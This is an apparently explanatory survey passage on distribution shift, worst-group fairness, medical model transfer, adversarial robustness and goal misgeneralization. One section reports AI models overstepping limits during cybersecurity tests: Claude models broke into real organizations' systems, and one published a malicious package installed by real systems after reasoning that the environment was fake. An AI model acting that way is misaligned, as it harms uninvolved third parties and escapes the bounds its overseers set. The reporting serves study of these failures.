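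The drop in a model's accuracy from fresh data of the kind it was trained on to a new kind of data can overstate the harm done by the shift, because the new data may be harder. For example, farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the individual heads harder for any model to pick out. Where they could, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the new regions, and tested both models on the same images. For wheat, the second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, a gap that harder images can't explain because the test images were the same.

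On the tumour data set Camelyon17, accuracy fell from 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals to 70.3% on images from a hospital not in the training data. This comparison doesn't control for image difficulty, so part of the 23-point drop could reflect harder images at the new hospital.

The land use data set in WILDS shows how shifts across time and region can combine. Koh and colleagues trained a model on satellite images taken before 2013. On other images from those years, its accuracy was 69.1% for Africa, higher than for Europe, Asia or the Americas. On images from 2016 and later, its accuracy fell to 32.3% for Africa but stayed above 55% for every other region. Checking the model for regional bias on the older images would have given no sign that Africa was at risk, so this is probably the clearest case in WILDS of a problem that an audit of group performance would miss unless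 it included a shift. When the researchers trained on the same number of images but took half of them from later years, accuracy for the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%.

Koh and colleagues then tried group DRO, CORAL and IRM, three methods that use information about domains. For group DRO, they used the domains as the groups. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features, which are the inputs to its last layer. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains.

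On Camelyon17, CORAL scored 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and group DRO 68.4%, all below the 70.3% for ERM. Repeated runs varied by six to eight points, so the ranking is unreliable, but there is no sign of improvement over ERM. Results on the other data sets with unseen domains were similar or worse, except on the wildlife photographs, where CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points. On the laboratory batches, IRM scored 8.2% and ERM 29.9%.

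CivilComments was the exception. It contains about 450,000 online comments that crowdworkers rated as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers grouped comments by which of eight identities they mentioned, such as female, Muslim or Black, and divided each group into toxic and non-toxic comments, which made 16 overlapping groups. Without this division, a model could be equally accurate for two identities while mostly flagging non-toxic comments that mention one and missing toxic comments that mention the other. ERM's accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, IRM to 66.3% and CORAL to 65.6%.

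The gains for CORAL and IRM came from resampling. Koh and colleagues had built both on a procedure that sampled equally from four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black people. That procedure scored 66.2% without either penalty. When they tuned the penalties' strength, the weakest setting they tried did best. A simpler method, which balanced toxic and non-toxic comments and ignored identity, reached 69.2%. The difference between its score and group DRO's was well within the variation between runs.

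Even the better models had very different error rates depending on which identity a comment mentioned. One version of group DRO wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mentioned Black people and 7% of those that mentioned Christians, a gap that would be a serious fairness problem for a moderation service.

### Controlled comparisons

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalization, but had tested them with different networks, data sets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ERM, under equal conditions. The experiment involved training 45,900 networks on DomainBed, a test suite of seven image data sets. Average accuracy on unseen domains was 67.2% for CORAL, the best method, 67.0% for ERM, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO.

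Their ERM models also beat the best earlier scores they had found, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on a collection that mixes photographs with cartoons and other artwork. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping and altered colours. They point out that other methods might also do better with the same improvements, so the result doesn't refute the earlier work. But it suggests that researchers had been comparing new methods with a weak version of ERM.

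These results depend on how developers choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the strength of a penalty. Developers who know nothing about the new domain must choose them by performance on the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested two ways of choosing that used only the old domains and a third that allowed limited access to the new one. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three.

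Checking settings against the new domain helped on one data set, Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with added colours. The relation between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. When the researchers chose settings using the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they could check against the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. So IRM can find a stable relation, but the researchers could not identify the settings it needed from the training domains alone. Developers who had labelled examples from the new domain could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly note that the easiest practical way to handle cartoons would be to collect and label a few.

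Idrissi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for worst-group accuracy, with 50 random combinations of settings for each method. Their simplest baseline, subsampling, discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images from each group, or 224 out of 4,795. Training on these gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO on all the data. Over four data sets, ERM averaged 73.5%, subsampling 78.8% and group DRO 80.5%. Group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, and subsampling was slightly ahead on the other three.

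Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is the exception because negation words appear in only a small share of its sentence pairs, so a model trained on it has to learn other cues. Subsampling then discards much useful data to remove a mild bias. They conclude that simple balancing may be enough only where a misleading cue dominates the data, as it does in Waterbirds.

Their ERM model also scored 85.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first reported. Idrissi and colleagues chose among trained models by their worst-group accuracy on held-out validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average over the four data sets, and every other method's fell by at least 10. Group labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Idrissi and colleagues end by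 asking whether the benchmarks reflect a real problem.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes freezing all but the last layer of a network after standard ERM training, then retraining that layer on balanced data. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0%. Evidently, the network had already learned what waterbirds look like during standard training, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

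Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 data sets and trained more than 10,000 models. They distinguish four kinds of shift: spurious correlations; class imbalance, where some answers are rare in training; attribute imbalance, where some kind of person or setting is rare but does not point to a wrong answer; and attribute generalization, where some kind of person or setting is missing from training. They also trained the network's feature layers and last layer separately, balancing the data for one or the other. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

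| Kind of shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The methods made progress in the top two rows. The third row corresponds to Hardt's point that there is less data about minorities, and the best gain there was about one point. The fourth row covers cases like the cleaning robot on a factory floor, where balancing did slightly worse than ERM. The methods therefore worked best on problems that are not quite the main concern of either field, although spurious correlations matter to both.

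*Change is Hard* assumes in its main results that developers have no group labels, so methods such as group DRO can only balance classes. Those methods did considerably better when the training data had group labels. But Yang and colleagues found that labels were less necessary for choosing a model than Idrissi and colleagues had thought. Models chosen by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, did about two points worse on average than the best possible choice, while those chosen by overall accuracy did 15 points worse.

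Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy can improve while a model becomes less useful. Suppose that 1,000 patients from one demographic group include 50 who are ill. A model finds 20 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10 of the healthy ones. If developers lower the threshold for flagging, it may find 40 of the ill but wrongly flag 190 of the healthy. Accuracy on ill patients doubles from 40% to 80%, and accuracy on healthy patients is also 80%, so worst-group accuracy doubles too. But precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, falls from 67% to 17%. In the study, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in the group where precision was worst. Yang and colleagues write that this would be alarming for chest X-rays such as those in CheXpert, the dataset with one of the study's largest gains in worst-group accuracy, from 41.7% under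 ERM to 75.8% with last-layer retraining.

### Larger models and more pretraining

These scores are all dated. ResNet-50 and BERT are tiny compared with the models of 2026, and a moderation service today might use a general language model that was never trained on CivilComments. The scores are still useful for comparing training methods on the same network, but they are little help in estimating how often a current model would fail.

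Yang and colleagues tested whether more pretraining helps by starting from networks pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection of photographs, a larger version of ImageNet, or an even larger collection. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently with each increase in size, probably because the larger collections contain plenty of ducks on lawns, so the network no longer has to learn about them from 56 examples. Among text models, however, newer designs did not clearly beat BERT.

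Pretraining doesn't prevent poor worst-group performance, at least for tables. TabPFN, a pretrained model, did worse than random guessing on its worst group in the simulations by Kim, Jo and Chae. Its general pretraining on tables gave it no way to detect that the cue that worked for the majority would fail for everyone else. Liu and colleagues say that large language models and models that also handle images still produce inappropriate content under distribution shift, despite substantial work on alignment.

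The old benchmarks are also harder to interpret with the largest models. Waterbirds works because researchers know exactly what is in its training set, which has 56 examples in the smallest group and 3,498 in the largest. Nobody can make such a count for a model trained on much of the web, and its training data may include the test images. A high score could then mean that the model recognizes birds or that it was trained on the test images.

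Ideas from this literature have stayed in use longer than its models. Kim, Jo and Chae still report worst-group accuracy, and the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues still presents the literature's reweighting methods. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a simple model, then gives the examples it got wrong more weight in a second round of training. When Yang and colleagues tested it without group labels, it averaged 60.1% over the 12 data sets, compared with 59.9% for ERM.

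### Known groups, trusted labels and single answers

Benchmarks like these are good at showing that a failure exists and at comparing remedies, because researchers can hold everything else constant. That control also limits them to failures that someone has thought of. Sagawa and colleagues knew that the background would mislead the network and defined their groups accordingly. In WILDS, the researchers chose the eight identities and had too few comments to reliably test combinations, such as comments that mention both Black people and women. They also selected data sets in which a shift caused a large drop in performance and left out others in which it did not. The WILDS results, including the average drop over its ten data sets, therefore do not show how often real shifts do harm.

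The benchmarks also treat their labels as correct. For CivilComments, at least ten crowdworkers rated each comment for toxicity, and the majority view became the label. If raters disagree more often about comments that mention Black people, some of the model's apparent errors reflect that disagreement, and no training method can remove them. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they could not test how well a model trained only on comments that mention Black people would do, because such comments made up less than 4% of the training data.

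Most of the models only classify, and even in the other tasks each answer is independent of the others. A model that mistakes a waterbird for a landbird does not act on the mistake, and the mistake does not affect its next input. The benchmarks can therefore show that a model relied on the wrong cue, but not what a system with a wrong goal would do over many steps.

None of the data sets in WILDS measures how well a model serves people of different demographic groups. CivilComments comes closest, but its groups depend on whom a comment mentions, not on who wrote it. Koh and colleagues found problems with the public fairness data sets they looked at. COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending, has only a few thousand rows, and the task in the widely used Adult data set is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which is not something anyone needs a model to do. Data about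 people often come as tables, in credit scoring for example, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) still describes benchmarks for shifts in tabular data as lacking.

### Whether weak results put both fields off

These results could have discouraged researchers in both fields. On DomainBed, eight specialized methods did no better than ordinary training, which offered little to a safety researcher who wanted systems to cope with unfamiliar situations. For a fairness researcher who wanted better results for a small group of patients, the methods helped mainly when a misleading cue or a rare diagnosis was involved. Even then, resampling or retraining the last layer usually did about as well as the more mathematically elaborate methods, which left less reason to organize a research programme around them.

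But machine learning researchers kept working on the problem. Koh and colleagues cited DomainBed's results when they published WILDS, and called robustness to real shifts a significant open challenge. Two years later, Yang and colleagues had 20 methods to compare. A benchmark on which every method fails can attract researchers, because anyone who succeeds will get the credit. So if fairness and safety researchers stayed away, the low scores can't be the whole reason.

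Some of the gains were large. Sampling the groups equally raised the score on waterbirds from 64% to 88%, and the method has the advantage of being simple. The two fields could have built on a modest common rule, such as balancing the data and choosing models by their performance on the worst group. The results were much more disappointing for unseen domains than for known groups, so disappointment better explains a loss of interest among safety researchers than among fairness researchers.

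The benchmark papers also had ties to both fields from the start. Open Philanthropy, which had funded the autocomplete study, helped fund Sagawa and colleagues' work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hoped that robust models would lead to "fairer, safer, and more reliable" systems. Yang and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in their first paragraph, and on the next page they equate the worst-group objective for demographic groups with minimax fairness, which makes the worst-off group's outcome as good as possible. Better scores might have strengthened these ties, but the papers give each one only a sentence or two, and the experiments would have been the same without it.

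The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats the two subjects as separate. It has about a hundred pages on out-of-distribution generalization, including benchmarks and adversarial inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues call fairness a core part of trustworthy machine learning but leave it out of the book. The core fairness concern they name is a lack of demographic parity, which worst-group accuracy does not measure.

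## How much unequal performance in real systems comes from distribution shift

Waterbirds' designers added its misleading backgrounds themselves, so they knew why models failed on it. With a commercial product or a hospital's model, people usually notice the unequal errors first and have to work out the cause later. The group with more errors may be rare in the training data, as distribution shift would suggest. But its records may also be less reliable, or the model may be predicting the wrong thing for everybody.

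One experiment can separate the first explanation from the others. Researchers train a second model on as many examples as the original, all from the group on which the original performs poorly, and test both models on that group. If the second model does much better, the mix of training data caused the original's poor performance. If it does no better, changing the mix is unlikely to help. The experiment requires access to the training data, which people outside a company rarely have.

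### Face analysis and speech recognition

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products that classify photographed faces as male or female, and found the most errors on darker-skinned women. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested commercial speech recognizers and found higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. Koh and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that standard models often do badly on under-represented groups. On this reading, the products resemble model 1 in the two-group example, which had a low average error because group B counted for little in training.

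That is plausible, but an audit of a finished product can't confirm it. The speech recognizers' training data are not public, so outsiders can't count the groups in them or train a second model. Public speech datasets offer some indirect support. Koh and colleagues searched them for a possible benchmark and found that some covered too narrow a range of speakers and accents, while others consisted of people reading aloud, as in audiobooks. A recognizer trained on such recordings would have to process unfamiliar speech from many users, especially those whose everyday speech is least like an audiobook.

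Both audits are old, and their error rates are weak evidence of how current commercial systems perform, but similar gaps still appear in newer reviews. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes a comparison by Benčević and colleagues of how well models outline skin lesions. The models scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct outline.

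### When more data from the group does not help

Koh and colleagues were able to run the retraining experiment on records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police officers stopped and searched pedestrians. They used 506,283 stops from 2009 to 2012 whose stated reason was suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Officers found such a weapon in 3.5% of these stops. A simple statistical model predicted whether officers would find one, using only what they could observe beforehand, such as whether the stop followed a radio call. Koh and colleagues studied the records as an example of real policing data. They oppose the policy as racially discriminatory and would also oppose a version improved by machine learning.

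They set the model's threshold so that it flagged 60% of the people who had weapons, and measured its precision, the share of flagged people who were armed. Precision was about 36% for white pedestrians, 18% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13% for Black pedestrians. They then compared two training sets of 155,929 stops each, one drawn from all pedestrians and the other only from Black pedestrians. The choice of training set changed precision for Black pedestrians by less than half a percentage point. The result was the same for the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision.

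The worst-served groups were not rare either, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues concluded that distribution shift could not explain the gaps. They did not try group DRO. Training on Black pedestrians alone had already put all the weight on the worst-served group.

They suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and that better predictions might need information that the forms do not contain. Part of the gap may also come simply from whom officers stop. An earlier analysis by Goel and colleagues found that Black people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were only a fifth as likely to have one as white people stopped on the same suspicion. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 white pedestrians stopped are armed, compared with 20 of every 1,000 Black pedestrians, and that a model flags 60%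 of armed people and 10% of unarmed people in both groups. It then flags 60 armed and 90 unarmed white pedestrians, a precision of 40%. Among Black pedestrians it flags 12 armed and 98 unarmed people, a precision of 11%. The model distinguishes armed from unarmed people equally well in both groups, so the gap in this example comes entirely from whom the officers stopped, and a different training set would not remove it.

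Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a health-care algorithm whose fault lay in what it predicted. Health systems used it to select patients for extra care, and it ranked them by the predicted cost of their care, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other costs $7,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts both costs exactly will rank the second person lower, even if its training data match the population perfectly.

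Koh and colleagues class this as an algorithmic problem unrelated to distribution shift. They add that many demographic differences in health outcomes come from factors like access to care. They also note that several investigations found fairly small differences in how well medical algorithms perform across groups.

### Moving a medical model to a new site

The role of distribution shift is clearer when a model moves from one place to another. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognize 26 common skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. They used 12,024 cases from a service in two American states, and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On new cases from the same service, accuracy differed between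 age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points, so the model would have passed most fairness audits. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

Their second example stayed within one American medical centre. They trained a model on patients in its general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it on patients in its cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about seven points in both places, but the model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for that age group in the cardiac units.

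Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8 but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. The reversed pattern is probably part of the reason, because a correction that helps a disadvantaged group in one unit can add to an advantage the group already has in another.

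A much larger experiment suggests that such failures are common but far from universal. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by comparing how often each group received the type of error that would delay treatment, such as a missed disease. The groups were defined by age, race, sex, or sex and race together.

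The corrections worked when models were tested on data from the same source as their training data. A model trained with ERM to detect enlarged hearts had rates of missed cases that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and a method that removes demographic information from the model's features closed this gap with little loss of overall performance, although fairer models sometimes did worse on other measures, such as calibration.

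Yang and colleagues then checked, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute, whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the outside data. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. In the remaining eight, fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, compared by age. Overall accuracy transferred much more reliably, with a high correlation in every case. A hospital that checks only a model's overall accuracy at a new site could therefore miss a large change in fairness.

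The gap between two groups changes when a shift affects one of them more than the other. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained in California to identify healthy X-rays and then moved to Boston. In California, it wrongly labeled ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. An average over both groups would have hidden how much worse the model got for women.

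*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a separate study from September 2025, reports a similar failure with medical records. A model that predicted prolonged opioid use became less accurate when the researchers applied it to the American veterans' health system, where prolonged use was more common, and it underestimated the risk for vulnerable patients such as those with depression. Differences between subgroups persisted after retraining, which the researchers interpret as a sign that population shifts can amplify existing disparities. The result could also be evidence against shift as the full explanation, as in the stop-and-frisk records, because a gap that survives retraining for the new population probably comes partly from how predictable each group's outcomes are.

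### Why several changes at once defeat a remedy for one

Schrouff and colleagues also examined what had changed between the American and Colombian skin cases. Their causal diagram assumed that age and sex influence which conditions people have, and that all three influence the photographs. For each variable, they reweighted the cases so that the variable's causes matched in the two data sets, then tested whether the variable itself still differed.

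The Colombian patients were older than the American patients. Among people of the same age and sex, three conditions differed significantly in frequency between the two datasets. The photographs differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For instance, older women with one common kind of growth typically had three photographs per case in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

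A method for correcting one kind of shift has to rely on something that stayed the same. Label shift, for example, is a change in how common each answer is. Suppose a model flags 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, and at a new clinic it flags 34% of all patients. If the disease looks the same in both clinics, developers can solve 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.34 to find that the disease's frequency *p* is 30%, then adjust the model accordingly.

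Now suppose the new clinic also has a different camera that makes the model flag 25% of healthy people. The correct equation is then 0.9*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.34, and *p* is only about 14%. Developers who did not know about the camera would adjust the model as if the disease were more than twice as common as it is. If the camera mostly affected pictures of older skin, the resulting mistakes would fall mostly on older patients, so the correction would create a new unfairness.

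Medical shifts are often of this mixed kind because a single unrecorded fact can affect many variables at once. In the intensive care example, the reason for a patient's admission influences age, other illnesses, treatment and length of stay, but the model didn't have access to it. One remedy with a mathematical guarantee uses only features whose relevant statistical relations stay fixed between sites. Schrouff and colleagues found that it would have left no usable features in this example. It also can't handle label shift, so it didn't help with the skin cases either.

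Most methods nevertheless address only one kind of shift. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists 26 studies of fairness under distribution shift. Nineteen address a single kind, including eleven that address covariate shift, and none addresses all five kinds that the survey distinguishes.

*Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses two kinds of shift at once. In its example, a classifier decides whether a person in a picture is cooking. It learns from photographs in which most of the men in kitchens are not cooking, and then has to classify artworks in which most of the men are. Both the image style and the relation between gender and the right answer have changed. The paper's method learns to separate an image's content from its style and from the sensitive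 attribute, and then generates training images with new combinations of these. It did better than earlier methods on four benchmarks. But it assumes that nothing else changes, and in particular that either the mix of groups or the mix of answers stays the same. In the Colombian skin data, both seem to have changed.

### AI agents that mistook the internet for a simulation

Field evidence from AI safety includes incidents with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability by giving them a fictional scenario and asking them to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that three models broke into real organizations' systems during such tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection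 open.

In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository for Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

Calling this distribution shift is an interpretation, but it has some support. The real internet was not the setting the instructions described, and a model trained mostly on older text might well find the year 2026 suspicious. Anthropic also acknowledged, in an assessment published in September, that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended scope.

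Anthropic diagnosed the incidents differently. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely, it attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

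Part of the evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with altered information. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, unlike a classifier that has never learned what a cartoon cat looks like. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

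Anthropic found no single root cause in the models' training, but adding more training situations aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This suggests that what training covers matters to some extent. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the models acted harmfully only when their reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake, as it was in the simulation.

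### Which causes robustness methods can reach

Nobody could calculate from these cases what percentage of unfairness comes from distribution shift. Researchers picked many of them because something had gone wrong, and the retraining experiment is clearest for the stop-and-frisk records. But the causes differ enough to show where a training method would help.

Under-representation is the easiest to address. Developers can collect more examples, sample the groups equally or use group DRO. If a condition is too rare or expert labels are too expensive, they may be able to generate examples. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models, a type of image generator, to add synthetic medical images of under-represented groups and conditions to the training data.

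Training methods can only partly prevent unequal performance in a new setting. In the chest X-ray study, Yang and colleagues compared each method's fairness on outside data with that of the fairest model they could have picked if they had seen that data. Across 42 combinations of data set, diagnosis and attribute, DANN came closest on average. DANN trains a model's features so that a second network cannot tell from them which demographic group a patient belongs to. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about demographics also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap on the original data. This is likely because models that use race or age as a shortcut for disease depend on a relationship that varies between hospitals. Removing demographic information carries a risk, however, because some attributes are medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

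Even so, a developer who knows nothing about the new site is partly guessing. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data early from the places where a model will be used, and monitoring its fairness after it is deployed. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical AI, does not require tests on outside data and relies on the developer's own assessment.

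Robustness methods mostly can't correct for noisy or biased records. Reweighting the stop-and-frisk forms can't add information that officers never wrote down, and DRO over a divergence ball may do harm by emphasizing mislabelled forms. It might help to record more about each case or, where the records reflect discrimination, to change the practice that produced them.

Robust training can't correct a wrong target either, as with the cleaning robot whose loss measured only visible dirt. If the health-care algorithm predicted costs equally well for every group in every hospital, it would still send too little extra care to Black patients. The remedy is to predict something closer to medical need, and finding a suitable measure of need depends more on understanding medicine and institutions than on training methods. Distribution shift is therefore one of several causes of unequal treatment,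 and fairness research that addressed only robustness would leave out some of the best-documented cases.

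## Experiments on adversarial inputs and goal misgeneralization

Research on adversarial robustness studies deliberate attempts to make a model fail, which the hospital and policing models did not face. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) reported that changes to an image too slight for people to notice could cause a neural network to misclassify it. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) ran this kind of test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network misclassified about 7% of new photographs. When an attacker could change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 out of 255, the network misclassified all of them.

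The altered photographs are a distribution shift that an opponent designs against a particular model, since they come from a distribution that the training data did not cover. Adversarial training, the defence that minimizes each example's worst loss, produces such photographs during training. For each training image, it calculates which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, makes part of that change, and repeats this several times without exceeding the limit. It then adjusts the network to give the right answer for the altered image. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the error on attacked photographs from 100% to 56.4%, while the error on ordinary photographs rose to 15.5%.

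### Which classes the defence protects

These averages hide large differences between classes. The table gives error rates for the two easiest and the two hardest classes.

| Class | Ordinary photographs, ordinary training | Ordinary photographs, adversarial training | Attacked photographs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
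| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error rate on ordinary pictures of cars by about 4 percentage points and protected two thirds of them from attack. For cats, it raised the error rate by more than 23 points and protected fewer than one in five pictures. Under-representation can't be the cause of this gap, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class.

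Xu and colleagues explain the gap with a simple mathematical model. Suppose two equally common classes differ in a single measurement. One class is compact, with values centred on −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The other is scattered, centred on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the lowest average error is about −0.34, which puts 5% of the compact class and 12% of the scattered class on the wrong side. Now suppose an attacker can move every value by 1 towards the other class. The centres are then effectively at −1 and +1, and the best cut-off rises to about +0.24, because raising it prevents more errors in the compact class than it adds in the scattered one. On unaltered data, this new cut-off lowers the compact class's error to about 1% and raises the scattered class's to about 19%. Average error rises by less than two percentage points, so the wider gap is more than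 a side effect of a worse model.

Giving the worst class more weight, the usual remedy, helped only partly. A network can fail on an attacked photograph because it would have misclassified the original too, or because it classified the original correctly but by too narrow a margin. Reweighting reduced the worst class's error on ordinary photographs by about 11 points, to 22.5%, but hardly changed the second kind of failure. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained the weaker classes against larger alterations. With both measures, the worst class's error under attack fell by about 13 points, to 69.5%, and average error on ordinary photographs rose to 17.0%. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a further significant improvement from another method, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of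 adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

Gaps like those between cats and cars also exist between demographic groups. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measured how far each group's inputs lie from a model's decision boundary, where its answer changes. In their illustration, two classifiers get every example right, so an audit that measured only accuracy would rate them equally. But an attacker could change the first classifier's answer for 70% of one group and 30% of another, and the second classifier's answer for 30% of each group.

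The exact distance to the decision boundary is too hard to compute for a large network, so Nanda and colleagues used known attacks to find an upper limit and a certification method to find a lower one. In almost every case, they found that models were less robust for some subgroups than for others, including some defined by race or gender. In one example, a small alteration changed a model's estimate of a Black woman's age, but an alteration of the same size did not change its estimate of a white man's age. They consider guessing ages from faces a flawed idea in itself and used it only as an illustration. They presented the work at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, and hoped it would lead to more research on fairness and robustness together.

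The two aims can also conflict. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that enforcing fairness between groups can make a model easier to attack, and traced the effect to the same distances from the decision boundary. A developer who checks only one property may therefore make the other worse.

For language models, the adversarial inputs of most concern are prompts meant to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The limit on pixel changes has no good equivalent here, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The problem was still unsolved in 2026. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that alignment training mostly teaches models what form their answers should take and changes little about how they reach decisions. The paper connects this to the models' continued vulnerability to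 adversarial prompts and harmful retraining.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Unlike a classifier that gets the answer wrong under attack, a system with goal misgeneralization competently does the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The paper defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but gets little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward from the one used in training.

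To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path: the agent was heading for one of a list of possible goals, or it was following a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable than the second does. They tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid. The calculated probability that a path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for one that led straight to where the goal had been in training, and about 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for their video games they relied on watching the agents.

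Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. They count a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would enable it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of what its designers intended, but its behaviour fits a different goal. They note that the model need not represent a goal internally.

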